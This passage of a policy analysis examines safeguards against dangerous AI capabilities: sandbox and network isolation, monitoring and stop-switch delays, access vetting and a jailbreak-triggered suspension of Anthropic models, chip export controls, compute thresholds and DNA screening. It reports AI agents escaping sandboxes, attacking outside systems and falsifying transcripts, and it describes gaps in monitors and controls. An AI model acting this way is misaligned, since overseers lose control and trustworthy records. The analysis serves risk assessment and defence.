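The safeguards that OpenAI had switched off might have helped. In later experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. These were preliminary tests of an attack the company already understood, but the results are a reason to keep such safeguards on unless a test requires turning them off.

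### Cutting the connection

OpenAI removed the shared service from the research environment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by August it had redesigned its network controls so that a break-in at one point should not by itself give access to the internet. In October it ended internet access during the training of its most advanced models, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

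OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards from training to public release. According to a Japanese press report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central control can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Removing the connection is close to Kletz's inherently safer design, because it leaves less for a model to misuse. But it is hard to be sure that the connection is gone. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These weaknesses existed three months after the attack on Hugging Face, in an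 environment that engineers had rebuilt to exclude them.

### Interventions that come too late

A stop switch helps only if somebody uses it in time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time the agent needs to do the harm

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* in June, shortly before the intrusion. They applied system-theoretic process analysis and two related methods to an imaginary but typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They concluded that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid command ineffective. One of their concerns was a 30-minute monitoring delay, which is long compared with how fast an agent can act.

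OpenAI's targets in August allowed for a similar delay. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If those targets still apply, the sequence could take an hour and 35 seconds, including 35 seconds for the halt itself. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find the gap in its sandbox. During the Hugging Face incident, agents exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half hour.

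On 27 June, staff saw the alert and let the run continue, so a faster switch would not have helped. The rule that staff must pause a run unless they can rule out a problem addresses that failure more directly. But it will interrupt harmless research, and managers may be tempted to relax it after enough false alarms.

Detection also requires records that agents can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, but this is reassuring only as long as agents can't alter those logs.

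It also has to be clear in advance who has the authority to stop an agent. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws mention powers to pause or restrict a model without naming anyone who holds them. The documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but no one who can reduce it. Companies may have assigned these powers privately, but outsiders can't check.

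### Keeping the inventory

A gap that nobody has listed does no harm until an agent uses it, but when there are many agents, some are likely to use it even if each one probably won't. In a hypothetical group of 1,200 agents, each with a 3 per cent chance of using the gap, about 36 would use it, and any of them might tell the others.

For a layers-of-protection analysis, a rough estimate of the chance that isolation fails is

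chance that the known barriers fail + (chance of an unlisted path × chance that the agent uses it)

A limit on the resources an agent can reach is only as reliable as the inventory of connections it is based on. To use invented numbers, suppose the known barriers fail 1 time in 10,000, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inventory has missed a path, and the agent would use a missed path 3 per cent of the time. The risk from missed paths is then 0.003, which is 30 times the risk from the known barriers. Making those barriers ten times stronger would hardly change the total risk, whereas halving the chance of a missed path would nearly halve it.

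Inventories go out of date because people keep adding connections for good reasons. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe lists of permitted commands and access rules but don't specify who writes them or monitors how they change. Code reviewers check each change separately, so they can approve fifty sensible permissions without noticing what those permissions allow in combination. A filter that reads one message at a time can similarly miss what several messages do together.

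Some of the connections belong to other companies. In August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked an outside system because a testing contractor misconfigured its set-up, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on a US congressman's website. Meta's inventory would have had to include the contractor's network. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should not continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models without structured safety documentation. That documentation would be a good place to list the connections and name the person who keeps the list current.

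None of this restrains an agent whose operator wants it to cause harm. A criminal running an open-weight model can give it any tools and put no limit on its budget. The limits that the target sets then matter more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that its users had left exposed on the public internet. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so copies of the old ones no longer worked.

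## Controlling who can use a model

Someone who wants to use an agent to cause harm won't limit what it can access, but they still need a model to run it. As long as the most capable models stay on their developers' machines, those developers can choose who gets an account, what each account can do and when to close it.

### Accounts, vetting and custody of the weights

Many accounts require only an email address and a payment card, which are easier to fake than a passport. In April 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that Anthropic would ask some users for a passport or driving licence before they could use parts of its service.

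Identity documents show who customers are but not why they want the model, so developers vet people who ask for riskier abilities and sort approved customers into tiers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's scheme for security work has had three tiers since October 2026, up from one. Only paying customers can apply.

Checks continue after a user gains access. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that are spread over many requests. A developer that finds misuse can close the account, which also stops the user's later attempts, including those using methods the developer doesn't know about. But a banned user may open another account, so the effectiveness of a ban depends on how well the developer checks identity.

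Controlling who can use a model depends on keeping its weights private. Security staff restrict which people and programs can read the weights, and can also cap the rate at which data leaves the network. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 3 terabytes. A thief could copy it in 50 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but would need about 35 days at 1 megabyte per second, which would give staff much longer to notice.

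### One model under two names

Anthropic launched the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for everyone, and its filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos had the cybersecurity filters switched off and went to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

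Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports one reason for the caution, which is that Mythos took 31 minutes in Anthropic's tests to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable made no progress on the company's offensive hacking tasks with the filters on, although nobody in that test was trying to evade the filters.

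Permissions can also vary by profession. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on. This is the same idea as giving the wholesaler's agent a credential only for supplier records.

OpenAI similarly gives only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity. Anthropic has kept its two names through later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one underlying model, which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use as Mythos.

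A vetted tier has to follow abilities rather than product names, as the scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* illustrate:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5, a general-use model, outperformed the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three tests when its safeguards were removed. If Anthropic had restricted only Mythos models, it would have left a more capable model without access controls. Its verification programme for security work now also covers recent Opus and Sonnet models.

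### The June 2026 suspension

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions.

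The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

The cause was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found in Fable 5, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. Once they had bypassed its safeguards, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

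The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, at least eight, could write the same demonstration.

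Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He told members that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and in his view they did not need to.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, which makes sense because the government knew who would be using it.

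On 30 June Lutnick announced that the department had withdrawn the controls on both models after evaluating the remaining "diversion risks" (the risks of the models reaching the wrong users). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement and adds that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Mythos 5 was available again only to a set of US organisations.

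Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block the next one. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The figure therefore measures how often Fable 5 withholds the help, but the user may still get it from Opus 4.8 unless that model's own safeguards intervene.

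### What the shutdown achieved

Anthropic closed a pathway by shutting down two models on the day it received the order, though it had only a sketchy account of the pathway. Fable 5's new classifier did not reach users for another two and a half weeks. The shutdown also blocked every other jailbreak of the two models, including any unreported ones, because it didn't depend on recognising them.

That speed could matter a great deal in a worse case, such as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's outside testers had found none in Fable 5 before the launch, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. When they do, a developer that can cut off access can stop the misuse while it works on a fix.

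The June episode is much weaker evidence that the shutdown prevented harm. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have used another company's model that evening to get what the Amazon researchers got.

The disruption was widespread, since Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything, because all the safeguards now in use have such weaknesses. Officials could fairly reply that a narrow jailbreak matters more when the model behind it is unusually dangerous, but Anthropic said the Amazon technique did not expose any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

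Even companies with only American staff lost service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that cutting off only foreigners would have been difficult because many people never log in to Claude. Their requests reach it through a sales platform, a coding tool or an agent. The developer knows which company owns the account, but the person typing may be an employee, a contractor or a customer in another country.

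To restrict access more precisely in an emergency, Anthropic would have needed to collect proof of nationality beforehand from its own users and from everyone who uses the model through third-party software. Most of these people would have provided their passports for an emergency that might never happen.

The government's legal authority to give such an order again is also uncertain. US export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is hard to count as a release, because the user never sees the weights or source code and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials might reply that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The essay responds that people can also, with effort, reconstruct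 source code from a finished program, yet the rules on release to foreigners in the United States exempt finished programs.

The order cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. One company sued on 23 June. A developer can still voluntarily suspend its own model, but a risk analyst should not count a government order as a dependable safeguard until its legal basis is clearer.

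### Requests that look alike

The best argument for controlling access is that whether some requests are useful or dangerous depends on who sends them. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to extort the hospital may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software. A filter receives nearly the same words from both, so it can't block the gang without also denying the security team help in defending the hospital.

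In biology, too, the same knowledge can be used to help or harm people. Snake venom, for example, led to the blood pressure drug captopril. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. That ability could help doctors develop better gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

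Vetting adds information that the text of a request does not contain. Its effect on the mix of users follows from a short formula:

odds that a user is malicious after vetting = odds before vetting × (share of malicious applicants who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and vetting admits 90 per cent of the honest applicants and 5 per cent of the malicious ones. The developer would admit 8,910 honest applicants and 5 malicious ones, but would also turn away 990 honest applicants. Vetting would reduce the malicious share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,800 without relying on a filter to judge anyone's intentions.

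How much the 5 matter depends on what one person can do with the model. The result is good if each could only steal a few passwords, but if any of them could start an epidemic, 5 is far too many, and the developer would want to keep some filters on even for vetted users.

Several layers can also weaken at the same time. Vetted security customers use Mythos with fewer filters, and some can also avoid the monitoring. Anthropic is building a system that will run automated safety checks on data stored in a customer's own systems. Until that system is ready, eligible customers in the cybersecurity programme who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. This is reasonable, because a security team's requests may describe holes in its own defences. But if such a customer has a dishonest employee, or someone steals its password,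 vetting may be the only layer left, and the customer has already passed it.

### Who decides, and who gets left out

A sound passport check can still fail to prevent misuse, because the account may later change hands or belong to a company that cannot watch all its staff. Stricter checks would help somewhat, but they would also require people to trust an AI company and its contractors with more personal documents. TechRadar found some Claude users already worried about what would happen to their documents.

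Vetting by organisation gives stronger proof that users are legitimate, but it also excludes more legitimate users. A large bank can show that it has a security department. An independent researcher may have only a record of finding flaws, and a small water company may have nobody with time to apply. Before the suspension, Anthropic was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 1 July, only US organisations got Mythos 5 back, while Anthropic negotiated on behalf of the rest. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

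Restrictions can also affect people the developer did not mean to exclude. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026), an article published hours before the government's order, reported that Anthropic had designed some of Fable 5's restrictions to keep Chinese AI laboratories out, and that the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers.

Whoever draws up the list also has the power to decide which banks, hospitals and governments can find the flaws in their software first, and which have to wait. In June a single official, Lutnick, approved organisations by name and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

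During the suspension, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what standard the department had applied, who would decide when access could return, and whether models that anyone can download had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). An engineer auditing a protection layer would ask roughly the same questions. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on releases and reminded companies that the department had ways to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing them with the government first.

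As long as a model is too dangerous to release to everyone and too useful to withhold entirely, somebody has to choose who can use it. If companies made that choice, power would still be concentrated in two or three of them. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit that power. In June, Anthropic asked for a similar process, set by statute, that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The order it received had few of those features.

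### How long the control lasts

Access control works while an attacker can't get a comparable model elsewhere. It can end in three ways, and the first to happen sets the limit:

time bought = the shortest of (time until a comparable open-weight model appears, time until someone steals the weights, time until someone copies the abilities through the model's answers)

Open-weight models set the most predictable limit on access controls. SecureBio estimates that they are about four months behind the best closed models in biology. In cybersecurity, Moonshot's own comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models suggests a lag of at least three months. With a four-month lag, an ability that first appeared in Mythos 5 in June would have reached open-weight models in about October. The lag differs between subjects and could change with one release, so four months is a rough figure for planning.

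It was already too late for access controls to contain what the Amazon researchers found, because other models matched Fable 5's demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot. Anthropic has since proposed that companies rate jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker models; how many kinds of attack they help with; how much work they take to use; and how easily people can find them. The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion.

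Each new model brings new abilities, so a developer that keeps vetting its users always protects roughly the latest four months of progress. Restrictions on older abilities mostly inconvenience honest users, and the developer could drop them as downloadable models catch up. The four-month lead is valuable only if defenders use it. A security team that waits a month for approval gets a three-month head start, and the suspension took another two weeks from teams already using Mythos 5. How much defenders can do with such a head start is also a central question in the debate about AI nonproliferation.

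Theft of a model's weights could end the protection immediately. If the chance of theft were 2 per cent a month (an invented figure), the total chance would be about 8 per cent over a four-month lag and about 38 per cent over two years. Weight security therefore matters more the further a developer is ahead. AI agents might also steal weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI did not report that they took any weights.

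A laboratory can distill a model without breaking into the developer's systems, by opening accounts, asking an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Each request may be ordinary, and the laboratory may be paying for it. According to the Fable 5 launch announcement, Anthropic had already identified large-scale attempts to train competing models this way in authoritarian countries. It gave Fable 5 a classifier that looks for such attempts and sends those requests to Opus 4.8, so the laboratory collects answers from a weaker model.

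Filters on dangerous subjects also limit what distillation can directly transfer, since a model can't learn from answers the original model never gave. But Fable 5's main selling point is its help with programming, and Anthropic can't withhold that from paying customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement suggests that a laboratory distilling only Fable 5's harmless coding answers might also get a model that is better at hacking, which it could publish without safeguards.

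Keeping the two tiers separate would make large-scale copying of Mythos's unfiltered answers harder to hide, because a few hundred vetted organisations are easier to watch than the general public. For models of this size, the laboratory also needs large numbers of advanced chips to train a model on the answers it collects, and a thief needs them to run a stolen model.

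## Controlling computing power

Training a model from scratch, distilling one from an existing model, and using a stolen copy all require the same advanced chips, so a government that controls the chips doesn't need to know which of these a developer is doing.

Chips are also physical goods, so they cannot be downloaded. Only a few companies can make them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training. They think inspectors could verify compliance because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading developer needs thousands of them.

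The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest AI training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations, and 30,000 of them would need about three months. A building with 30,000 such chips uses as much electricity as a town, which makes it hard to hide.

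### Export controls

Since 2022, the United States has required licences to export certain advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and has both tightened and loosened them. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such exports with case-by-case review. The conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require the buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

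That last condition addresses an old gap in controls on shipments, which did not stop a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip from renting time on the same chip in another country. BIS has been extending its rules to cover such routes. In May 2026 it clarified that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies wherever they are located, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight. In November it issued a rule on renting, which BIS (2026) said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

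According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that are networked to work as one, and the rule still applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

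At the training speed assumed above, 750 H100s could perform almost 10²⁵ operations in a year. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the limit and still do a great deal of training, though not at the scale of the leading developers.

Enforcing the rule depends on cloud companies finding out who their customers are. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, from January 2025, warned them that helping a foreign customer train an advanced model could make them complicit in an illegal export of its weights. Four months later, the department announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of the rule. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. But a customer can hide behind a shell company, or rent a modest number of chips from each of several unconnected providers.

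Smuggling is a more direct failure of these controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Assuming each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, that is about a million chips.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this gap could be innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. However, the servers that pass through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI hardware can explain those prices. Their 1.5-gigawatt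 total also relies on private data, so outsiders can't fully check it.

US export controls are aimed at countries. A criminal group in an unrestricted country can buy or rent chips like any other customer, so an analyst whose initiating event involves such a group should give these controls no credit.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

One proposed way to counter chip smuggling is to have chips report their location. A trusted "landmark" server sends a chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than a signal can cover the distance.

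CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found this method the most robust and feasible when physical inspections back it up. The method would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but not trivial cost. The report warns that such systems have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times.

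Congress is considering adding the Chip Security Act, which would require chip tracking, to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking, but never in writing.

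The bill may not require anything as strict as timed replies. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspection. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the owner can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

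Even perfect tracking would show only that a chip was in the approved building. Its user could be on another continent, and could be training a model, running one or forecasting the weather. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate how close various measures are to being usable. They see no technological hurdles to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres. They give their lowest rating to chip features that would verify location or restrict use, meaning that these lack working prototypes or that important parts are still undefined. For now, checking what chips are doing would mostly require giving inspectors access to the building.

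### Rules that count only training

Some rules apply to training runs rather than to chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect the weights. The threshold determines which developers have to maintain other safeguards, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from training a model.

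Scher and colleagues would go much further. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would apply only to new training runs, but developers have already exceeded that limit for some public models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

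These two limits would perform quite differently against someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro. That person hasn't trained anything, so a training threshold doesn't apply to them. But the model's weights fill about 3 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so simply holding the model takes 38 of them. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, these would cost about $1.2 million, and they would exceed the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips. A limit on the chips themselves can therefore catch a use that its authors didn't have in mind, whereas a rule that counts training operations is partly pathway-bound. (It would not catch a smaller or heavily compressed model.)

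Compute thresholds can also miss fine-tuning. In the *Deep Ignorance* models, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning partly restored the missing biology knowledge in about 17 hours on two chips. Even at an H100's top speed, that is only about 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Distillation also lets a developer benefit from another company's training without repeating all of it.

A developer can also use more computation when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times more computation in training reduces the computation needed for each run by about a factor of ten. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using about ten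 times as much computation on each answer. That would be prohibitively expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but a minor expense for someone who wanted a few dozen answers.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better training methods keep reducing the number of operations that a given capability requires. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement halves every eight months. The time until it takes only 10²⁵ is

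8 months × log₂(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁵) = 8 × 3.32 ≈ 27 months

After that, a developer could build the same capability without crossing the EU's threshold.

The eight-month figure is a historical estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and put the halving time at 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Researchers have since tried other methods. The most recent language-model figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) is a 3.22-fold improvement per year. Gundlach and colleagues obtained it from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can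 complete, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a far higher rate. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the successive models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The weighted average of the slopes is 60-fold a year, and the median is about 16-fold.

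| Estimate | Yearly fall in operations needed | Months from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 28 (range 15 to 48) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2-fold | 24 (range 14 to 64) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 22 |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 15 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 |

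Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues measured improvements in pretraining, while MIRI's figure includes everything that helps a later developer catch up, such as distillation and better post-training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's essay argues that the figure for catching up lies between threefold and 60-fold, which seems right. That figure is the relevant one for a threshold, because someone who wants last year's capability can use all of these shortcuts. A threshold with a tenfold margin might therefore last between seven months and two years.

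A computing threshold may also be wrong from the day it takes effect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the training computation they need to reach the same capability. If one developer needs 10²⁶ operations, another might need fewer than 2 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold.

Regulators can lower the threshold, but *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how each reduction brings smaller clusters under the rule, until dangerous training fits on clusters that nobody monitors. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations would take 500 times as many. If the computation required halves every eight months, sixteen H100s would be enough in six years. At MIRI's fastest rate,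 they would be enough in eighteen months. A limit on chips therefore works for longer than a threshold with a tenfold margin, but it also eventually stops working.

Researchers disagree about whether chip controls would slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress in algorithms may result from growing training budgets, in which case restricting chips would slow both. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, finds that half of 36 innovations used in two leading models would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The two findings are compatible if researchers can discover a method with little compute but it helps mainly in large training runs. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. Restricting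 research would be far more intrusive and harder to verify, since ideas have none of the physical properties that make chips easy to control.

### Who gets there first, and with how many copies

Large amounts of computing power still matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of 7.5. Efficiency improved most below the frontier, where the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. Companies are also spending as if scale matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

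The threshold calculation can also be used to estimate the leader's head start. If the computing power needed for a capability halves every eight months, a rival limited to a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach that capability 27 months later. If the rival's computing power also grew fourfold a year, it would take about 11 months. Export controls that slow this growth therefore delay the rival, although they can't permanently prevent it from reaching the capability. The observed lag of open-weight models is around four months, shorter than either estimate, so an analyst shouldn't count on the full delay.

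Chips also limit how many copies of a model someone can run, which matters a great deal for some harms. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face, and a criminal who wanted to search thousands of companies' software for flaws would need computing power on a similar scale. A person who wanted help with one dangerous virus might need only a single copy for a few weeks. Chip controls can therefore keep limiting large cyberattacks long after they have stopped being an obstacle to the person seeking a virus, though that person would still have to turn a design into physical DNA.

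## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design for a virus or a toxin can't be used until someone makes the DNA. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which can screen each order before filling it. This screening applies whether the design came from a closed model, a fine-tuned copy of an open model, or no model at all.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides, and the order of the nucleotides is called its sequence. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein, which is a chain of units called amino acids. Some toxins are proteins, and viruses use proteins to get into cells. Policy documents usually refer to "nucleic acids", which include both DNA and the related molecule RNA.

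Screening is older than the AI models that now worry biosecurity specialists. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a series of reactions by companies and the government.

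### Three checks on an order

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the usual process, which has three parts:

1. **Sequence comparison.** Software compares the order with a database of known pathogens, toxins and other "sequences of concern", and flags any match above a set threshold. It compares both the DNA and the protein that the DNA would produce, because a resemblance may be clearer in one than in the other.
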